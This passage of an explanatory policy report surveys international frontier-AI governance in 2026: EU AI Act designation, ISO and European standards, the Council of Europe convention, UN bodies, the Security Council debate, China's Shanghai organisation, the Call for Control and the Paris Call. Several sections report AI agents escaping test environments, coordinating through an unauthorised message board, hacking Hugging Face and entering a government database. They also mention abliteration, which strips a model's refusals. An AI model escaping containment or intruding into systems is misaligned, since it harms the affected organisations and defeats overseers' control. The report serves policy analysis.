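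The Act allows for some of this, because the threshold creates only a presumption and the real test is what a model can do. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

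The presumption can also apply to a model that is not especially capable. The provider may then argue that it should not apply, but cannot use the model's safeguards as an argument. The Commission's view is that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks that need managing, which seems right, since safeguards can fail or users can remove them.

The Commission can also change the compute threshold, and reviewing it was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would spare companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, while lowering it would bring in efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 along with many harmless ones. Neither change would solve the basic problem, so designation will probably matter more as the technology improves.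 But designation is slower, because a provider below the threshold has duties only once the Commission has examined its model and informed the company, while a provider above it has them as soon as its model qualifies.

### What an ISO certificate proves

Companies often cite ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence that they develop AI responsibly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard for management systems in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routine checks an organisation uses to run part of its work.

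To obtain a certificate, a company first decides which products or departments to cover. It writes an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, and chooses controls from a list in the standard, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An outside auditor reads the documents and checks whether staff follow them. Anthropic, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google have obtained certificates for at least some of their services.

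The auditor does not test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A certified company could release a very risky model if it had assessed the risk, accepted it at the right level of management and kept proper records. The certificate is still useful because an outsider has examined the company. It can show, for instance, that someone is responsible for dealing with incidents, which an OECD report cannot.

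SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, writes the AI standards. The American standards body, ANSI, provides its secretariat. China is a full member, so the committee, unlike the Network, includes both leading AI powers. Companies have no votes, but their employees fill many seats in national delegations and write much of the text. Large companies can spare people for years of meetings, which gives them an advantage over universities and campaign groups.

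### European standards are late

European standards have a stronger legal effect. If the Commission approves one as a "harmonised standard" under the AI Act, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding duty. The code of practice does not provide that presumption and, according to the Commission's guidelines, is a temporary tool for use until such standards exist.

The work takes place in JTC 21, a committee run by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The national standards bodies of 34 countries can take part, including the British one, so the UK helps to write standards for an EU law even though it is outside the EU. Companies from outside Europe can take part through their European offices, and staff of Huawei, IBM and Microsoft have been involved.

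In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, originally due by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. The first draft to go out for public comment, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and Lawfare reports that it tied the delay to whether the standards were ready. The final law instead sets fixed dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

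The Commission's 2023 request for standards did not cover the safety duties for frontier models, and the code was still the main reference for those duties when the AI Office sent out its questions in August 2026. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". Waiting may have some benefit, because the Network's members still disagree about some basics of evaluation, and a standard written too early could commit companies to poor tests for years.

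### One promise, from pledge to law

The promise to have a safety framework shows how a voluntary commitment can become something that a regulator can check.

| Text | What it asks for | Who can check | What happens if a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, October 2023 | A disclosed policy on managing risks | Anyone, if the company discloses it | Nothing |
| Seoul pledge, May 2024 | A published framework with risk thresholds | Anyone who reads it | Criticism |
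| EU code, July 2025 | A detailed framework, given to the AI Office | The AI Office | The company can no longer rely on the code as proof |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, through the code or by other adequate means | The AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published framework that the company follows | The state's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million for each violation |

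The EU code is more precise than the earlier Seoul commitments about how companies should organise risk management. At Seoul, each company promised to assign responsibilities and enough resources for managing risk, but a company could claim to have done so by naming one employee as safety lead, even if that person had too little time for the job. A signatory to the EU code must assign four separate responsibilities and describe them in its framework. Someone manages each risk, others provide support and monitoring, others check that the controls work, and a senior body oversees them all. The signatory must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power these roles require.

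There was still room for argument, so in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It compares the four responsibilities with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist that an official could use to question a company point by point. The White House accord of September 2026 has four similar layers, but under the accord the companies and the auditors they hire do the checking.

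The Californian law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework, and they must explain how it takes account of national and international standards. A good standard on frontier risks would therefore be immediately useful in California as well as in Europe.

The EU code is weaker than the Seoul promise only on publication. Signatories give their full framework to the AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company such as Mistral can therefore meet all its European obligations without publishing what it promised to in Seoul.

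## The Council of Europe convention, the United Nations process and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

The EU can fine foreign developers because they want to sell their models in Europe. Most governments don't have a market that gives them this leverage, and many have turned to treaties and the United Nations instead. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, the UN has a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and China has founded an intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. None of the three sets limits on the capabilities of frontier models.

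### Who has signed the convention

The Council of Europe opened its convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU and nine states, including Israel, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, signed that day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, including the EU (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database listed no new signatures as of 23 October.

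Fifteen of the 20 states that have signed are members of the Council of Europe. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately, since the EU acts for all 27. Of the Council of Europe's 19 non-EU members, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

China and India are not signatories, but neither has been eligible to sign. Until the convention takes effect, only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the 11 outside states that helped to draft it can sign. Other countries can join later by invitation.

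The convention has attracted signatures much more easily than ratifications. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. In October it was still the only party to have ratified, and the convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force. If the last of these came on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

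The United States signed the convention under President Biden. Ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Trump administration, which opposes global governance of AI, is unlikely to ask for one.

### Why it is not an agreement on frontier models

The parties to the convention want the use of AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their typical concern is a public authority that uses software to decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a place on a police watch list. Under the convention, a state must ensure that people harmed by such a system can find out enough about it to challenge the decision and have somewhere to complain. It must also have a way to assess and reduce risks to rights, and must consider banning uses that are incompatible with those rights.

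These rules apply to a frontier model once someone uses it for such a purpose, just as they would to a much simpler program. But the convention has no category for the most capable models, and it does not require testing models for loss of control or for the ability to help with biological weapons.

Its exemptions also remove much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- **National security.** A state does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. It must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions in those activities.
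- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If a company trained a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks, used it only in its own laboratory and later supplied it to an intelligence agency, the convention would probably not apply at any point. However, the exception for harmful testing could matter more than its drafters expected. Models under test broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 and may well have exposed people's private data, so a state could argue that the convention covers such tests.

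States with large intelligence services would probably not have signed the treaty without the security exemption. The treaty could one day bind the United States and the United Kingdom, but it would not cover their security uses of AI, which are the uses they most want to keep to themselves.

The Council of Europe also deals directly with companies, and in 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. The agreement may help with training or advice, but it does not make Microsoft a party to the convention.

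### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states had agreed in principle to both a year earlier, in the Global Digital Compact.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and report every year, without recommending policies. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects.

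The consensus ended when the General Assembly chose the panel's members in February 2026. It voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

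Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is also one of the panel's two co-chairs. The two projects differ mainly in breadth. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers AI's benefits and subjects such as inequality. The US government has backed neither the report's latest edition nor the panel, although American scientists work on both.

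The panel has been quicker than most UN bodies. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, it published a brief on the incident, giving governments without their own testers an expert account while the breach was still news. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as quoted in Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

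But the panel has no right to demand information from a company. It can work only with what developers, victims and governments disclose.

### The Global Dialogue

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Governments launched it at a high-level meeting in September 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. The General Assembly scheduled the first full session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, each lasting no more than two days.

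The sessions formally produce a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, rather than a negotiated text. Diplomats can use the summaries in 2027, when the UN reviews the Global Digital Compact. Governments don't have to accept or reject the summaries, so they can easily take part, but it is hard to get them to commit to anything.

On 24 November 2026, four months after the date set for the Geneva session, Guterres called for countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Geneva session had evidently not settled any of this. The ministers at Seoul had wanted something similar in May 2024, when far fewer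 governments were involved, and had not achieved it either.

### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that can adopt decisions binding on every member state. It held its first formal meeting on AI under a British presidency in July 2023 and its second under an American one in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened an open debate in September 2025, where Michael Kratsios said the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

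France called the Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, the first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable models. It argued that these risks fell within the Council's remit because AI gives more people expertise they could use for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

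Governments took very different positions:

| Country | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism to govern AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and prepare better for accidents |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |
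| China | AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", and companies should accept public regulation and oversight |
| Russia | People must stay in control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls for itself |
| Liberia | The Council should act before a disaster, without regulating either too much or too little |

Most of these accounts come from *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese state news report, and *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026).

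Russia's position at the meeting was close to the American one on the main point, since both countries want to keep decisions about AI under national control. Russia differs in accepting international talks, provided they are between governments and proceed by consensus, which would give every participant a veto. Reports of the meeting often reduced it to a split between the United States and China. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also contrasts American opposition to global controls with China's acceptance of oversight within the UN.

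China's position is also unclear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and called for more open-source cooperation. Both positions would help Chinese developers, whose open-weight models compete with closed American ones. China may sincerely want oversight, as its signing of the Bletchley Declaration suggests, but nobody has yet asked it to accept a specific inspection or limit.

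### What the companies asked for

The Council also heard from Bengio and the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) details their requests, which were more specific than those of most governments.

All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio proposed a common definition of an incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents did. These records could show defenders how an agent got in, while a company's own summary might leave out embarrassing details.

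Altman and Amodei also asked for common standards for testing frontier models. Amodei called for a way for states to verify each other's commitments, and for "narrow agreements" that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The ban would be the easiest of these proposals to negotiate because a treaty already prohibits developing those weapons. It would therefore add little to existing law, though it might lead governments to require the relevant tests.

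American executives were therefore asking the Council for international standards while their government was warning against such standards. Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The companies have commercial reasons to prefer one international test to dozens of national ones, but that doesn't make the proposal bad. Six days later, Altman's and Amodei's companies signed the White House accord, which has no international element.

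The Security Council is unlikely to adopt such standards itself. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, which include the United States.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been more willing to deal with each other privately. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes what Fortune called their first AI dialogue, although officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Such a deal could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one country mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it would not include any other countries.

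### Military use

The panel and the dialogue are limited to civilian AI. The Council of Europe's convention excludes defence, and the Bletchley Declaration does not mention it. Armies can therefore use a frontier model in ways that none of these agreements addresses, even if several of them apply to the model's civilian uses.

The division is increasingly artificial. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, and that current wars were being used to test AI that helps select targets. He again called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He also insisted that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

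The Security Council can discuss military AI because its mandate is peace and security. In September 2025, speakers there warned that weaponised AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. At the November 2026 debate, Fu said that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace but could also escalate conflicts, as People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports. But the permanent members include the countries with the most advanced military AI, and any permanent member can block a rule it dislikes.

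Leaving out military use made the civilian bodies possible. The General Assembly could hardly have created the panel without a vote if the panel were also meant to examine American, Chinese and Russian weapons.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

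AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, names Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. These make 28, or 29 if China is counted separately from the 12, so at most one founder comes from elsewhere. The United States, Canada, Australia and nearly all of Europe therefore stayed out. Belarus, Russia and Serbia are the only European founders named, and none of them has signed the Council of Europe's convention.

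Brazil, one of the founders, also joined the Bletchley Declaration and attended the G7's digital meeting in May 2026 as a guest, so it has not chosen one camp. A country without frontier developers has little to lose by joining both camps, and may get training, models or computing power from either.

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, the organisation is to promote international cooperation and global governance and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". It will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and work by "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. China's foreign ministry had earlier presented the proposal as a response to developing countries' wishes and a way to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that do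 not.

Safety is one of three qualities named in this account, and the reported aims do not mention frontier models, tests, incidents or risk thresholds. The organisation could take these up later because a permanent body with staff, unlike a summit declaration, can expand its work. At its founding, though, its reported aims were closer to those of the New Delhi declaration than to those of the Bletchley declaration.

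China wants the organisation to complement the UN. Fu said two weeks after the signing that China would consult other countries on the future of AI governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026). China might want a separate body in Shanghai even if it is content with the UN, because it could offer its partners technology there without first getting the agreement of 193 states. Western governments similarly set up the Network of safety institutes without first getting that agreement.

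### What Chinese companies promised at home

China is the only member of the Shanghai organisation known to have a leading frontier developer, so the organisation's influence on safety will depend heavily on what Chinese companies do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance linked to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Of these six, only Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge, so the Chinese commitments covered several important developers outside that pledge.

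| Subject | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources for managing risk | Set up a safety team and a system for managing risk |
| Testing | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Safety tests, including red-teaming, before release |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data, software and computing infrastructure |
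| Openness | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose what models can do and where they fall short |
| Research | Study the risks that AI poses to society | Study the safety of frontier systems |
| Intolerable risk | Set thresholds, and "in the extreme" do not develop or deploy | No promise to publish thresholds or to stop |

The Chinese and Seoul texts agree on most routine matters, and a company that fully followed the Chinese text would meet much of what the Seoul text required. The Chinese text puts more weight on protecting data, which Chinese law already regulates closely. It lacks the Seoul text's promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

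That difference matters less now that American companies have weakened their promises to stop. The lack of a published framework may matter more, because it makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a Chinese company lowers its standards. Chinese developers must still register many of their public services with the authorities, who can order changes whether or not a company has made a voluntary pledge. But those rules mostly concern content and social stability, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

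### An accord to protect supply chains

In November 2026 the United States and eight other governments joined a new international agreement on AI. They will work together to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks linked to China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report.

The accord belongs in a list of AI safety agreements only as a contrast. Its members want to protect AI technology from China, whereas the Bletchley governments were concerned about the harm AI could do to people. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model's weights serves both aims, but China and the United States cannot use an agreement aimed at China to settle how to test their models. The accord does show that the Trump administration will make multilateral commitments on AI when it chooses the partners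 and the purpose.

### Wide membership and little hold over developers

The strongest argument for the UN is that nearly every country is a member. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Most of those countries have no safety institute or frontier AI company to regulate, and were not invited to the Bletchley summit. Guterres argues that most states have had "little say" in technologies that will shape their futures. A rule they had helped write would be harder to dismiss as a way for rich countries to protect their lead.

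Wide membership also helps with incident reporting, because a warning system covering only ten states would leave out most of the countries an escaped agent could reach.

The objection is that the UN has almost no power over the few companies that develop frontier AI. Most of them are American, and at the same General Assembly Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The panel cannot inspect models, the dialogue cannot adopt rules, and the Security Council cannot act against an American veto. China is friendlier to the UN, but the Shanghai organisation has not published any limits for Chinese developers. The leaders who launched the Call for Control two days before the Council met evidently thought the existing bodies were not enough, since they proposed a new institution linked to the UN.

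Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomes the calls for cooperation but thinks countries should not wait for them to succeed. He wants every government to license AI systems, hold companies and executives liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. This would avoid the American veto, because a state can close its own market without permission. It would work well for the EU or India, but a small country that banned a leading model would mainly deprive its own people of it and have little effect on the developer.

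Small countries would have more influence if they acted together and applied the same test, but they would need to agree on that test and have evidence they all trust. The panel can supply some of the evidence. Agreeing on the test is harder, but it would not require American consent if enough other markets took part. The companies have already told the Security Council that they would welcome such a test.

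## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, two groups of governments started work on common rules for frontier models without waiting for the United States or China. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, and France followed with the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. Both groups were much smaller than those behind the Paris and New Delhi summit declarations, and wrote about dangers that those declarations had left out.

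### How Norway gathered support

Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that by mid-September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with other leaders about AI. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a research team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the pace of AI development.

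Most governments already license arms companies and decide where they may sell. Few have comparable powers over AI companies, least of all over foreign ones, so Støre could do little alone. He planned to raise the subject at the UN General Assembly, and the Call appeared as leaders gathered there. The page of the President of the Republic of Finland lists the 22 people who had signed by then:

| Region | Signatories |
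|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
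| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Mark Carney (Canada) |

Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and presidents or heads of government signed for the other countries. Ten of the 20 countries, including Norway and Finland, had not attended the Bletchley summit. None of the 20 is home to any of the most advanced AI companies, although Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have AI developers.

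The Finnish president's page lists no later endorsers.

### What the leaders asked for

The leaders said they were acting because of recent incidents in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real computer systems without permission. They wanted stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which was also a concern at the New Delhi summit.

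The leaders' first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Only a law can make such testing mandatory for a company. The leaders could propose such laws at home but do not promise to. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to assess their risks. The other 12 have no such shared law.

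The leaders also want qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". This is useful because an evaluator with only a customer's access to a model may never find out what it can do without its safeguards.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures". That fits the Call's first demand, the only part where the word "mandatory" appears, but the Call itself is not binding.

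The second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU could begin straight away, since they already belong to the Network of institutes, where they make up half the membership.

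Finally, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards and "enable verification", meaning let states check that others have kept their commitments. It would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. Under the leaders' plan, governments could have met before the model's release to discuss how to protect their own networks. But they would first have to agree on a common threshold, which the ministers at Seoul never did, and then require companies to report when a model crossed it.

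Creating the institution would also take time. The UN took about a year and a half to go from agreeing in principle on a scientific panel to appointing it, and that panel has no powers over anyone. The wording "explore creating" is realistic given that the United States opposes the proposal, but it lets a government support the Call without supporting the institution.

### The governments that did not sign the Call

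Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The American absence is the easiest to explain, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI in general. China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai two months earlier and may have preferred to promote that.

France's absence is more surprising and made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had called the Security Council meeting on AI that took place two days later, and argued there for a global mechanism within the UN, so it is unlikely to have objected to an international institution in principle. Emmanuel Macron may have wanted to lead his own initiative, as he did seven weeks later. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan too, saying in the week of the launch that he wanted to broker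 a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

### Macron's meeting on 9 November

On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation, Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives, researchers and experts, some in the Élysée Palace and others by video. According to Stanciuc, the participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

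Macron exaggerated when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developer responsibility. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

The Paris Call's main advance on the September text was that companies also signed it, so those who would have to do most of the work made commitments themselves. The companies and governments agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Several of the companies had signed the White House accord that same autumn or joined earlier voluntary pledges, none of which relied on a regulator.

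### Common tests and published results

The first of the three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want it to focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also want it to cover risks from models that become more autonomous or stop acting as people intend, including loss of control.

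The signatories set no date for the framework and put nobody in charge of writing it. Much of the technical work will probably fall to the Network, which they mention as a way to make test results easier to compare. Canada, France, Japan, the UK and the United States are individual members of the Network, so American officials could still influence the tests.

The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. In the version on the Dutch government's page, the repository could hold instructions for red-teaming, benchmarks, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. An official in Sierra Leone, for example, could then compare two models without the staff or access to test either.

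How much appears there will depend on what counts as sensitive, and the signatories do not say who decides. By July, the Network's members had also not agreed how flexible a common report template should be. Even so, the Paris commitment goes further than the White House accord, which does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements.

### Responsibility for safety and for damage

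In the second commitment, governments and companies promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. Companies have nothing to comply with in a country without such standards, even though this sounds like the toughest promise in the Paris Call. The American government has set no compulsory safety standards for frontier models. An American company could therefore keep the promise at home by doing very little, though it would still have to follow the AI Act in Europe.

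Policymakers recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. An OpenAI agent had recently got into an Australian government database of health statistics. If a similar intrusion caused heavy losses, the victims would need to know which country's law applied and whom they could sue. The signatories say clearer rules would also help companies plan for their legal risks. But they leave each country to write its own rules, so two countries could easily give the same victim different answers.

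Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to "working on" a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight, but a company could meet that commitment for years without completing the structure. They only recognise the importance of monitoring new capabilities in real time and of reporting lines that protect their researchers. The reporting lines deserved a firmer commitment, given the September report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings.

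The developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They want to address this without losing the benefits of open models for research. Nobody has a reliable way to do both, which may be why they made no firmer commitment.

### Alerts before and after an incident

The third commitment is about sharing information. The signatories want alerts to pass quickly among companies, among governments, and between the two. Alerts should cover serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and early signs that serious harm may follow.

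Suppose an agent escapes from one company's test environment through an unknown flaw in widely used software. Other developers may be running agents on the same software. If they hear about the flaw within hours, they can fix it before their agents find it. A public report two months later would be of little use. The signatories also want to classify incidents the same way, because otherwise one company might send an alert about something that another treats as a routine fault.

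Most of this is still tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The September Call asked governments more directly for shared reporting, but it did not explain how to organise it either.

In this part of the Paris Call, governments make one firm promise, which is to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. It should be fairly easy to check whether each government has opened such a channel. The EU's AI Office already has one, so Finland, France and the Netherlands, as EU members, have less left to do.

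### A way to stop a model during training

The developers' most specific promise is to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including training, internal use and models already on the market.

Such a mechanism could halt training if the model tried to leave its test environment. During internal use, it could cut off an agent's computing power and revoke its passwords while engineers found out what the agent had been doing. To keep the promise properly, the company would also have to know where all its agents were running and what they could reach.

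This wider coverage is important because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. The pre-release tests that leaders demanded in September would not necessarily prevent such an accident, since it can happen during a test.

The developers do not say when they would shut a model down. At Seoul, companies had promised to stop work on a model if its risks were too high, but did not describe a mechanism for stopping it. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed both texts, so they have committed to both a condition for stopping and a means of doing so. But each company still decides for itself when a risk is intolerable, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

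The wording leaves other gaps. The developers give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of suitable mechanisms, so a company might argue that limiting a model's access to the internet is enough. They have not agreed to let anyone test the mechanisms. A shutdown would be most useful if an agent had copied itself to someone else's server, but the agent would then be outside the developer's control.

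### Two lists, a day apart

The first list of signatories, on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, differs from the list the Dutch government published the next day.

| | Canadian page, 9 November 2026 | Dutch page, 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same companies without Sakana AI |
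| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None |

The three additional countries probably joined after the meeting, since the Canadian page described its list as open and still changing. The Dutch page describes its list as one of political leaders and chief executives, which would explain why it has no civil society groups. Neither explains the absence of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that disappeared from the list when Japan's government appeared on it. The company may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake.

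The Dutch list, with nine countries and nine companies, is the more recent of the two. Stanciuc's article came out on the evening of 10 November, hours after the Dutch page, but still listed six countries and ten companies.

Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. Fifteen countries that signed the Call for Control in September are missing from the Paris lists, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and so is the European Commission. They may not have been at the meeting, so their absence does not show that they disagreed with the text. In total, 24 countries have signed at least one of the two.

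The list of companies also includes fewer developers of frontier models than its length suggests. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models trained by others. Seven of the nine companies, all except Hugging Face and Synthesia, had already signed the entire EU code of practice, so they had existing duties to examine the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control if their models were advanced enough.

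### Who stayed out of the Paris Call

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. None of the four is known to have given a public reason.

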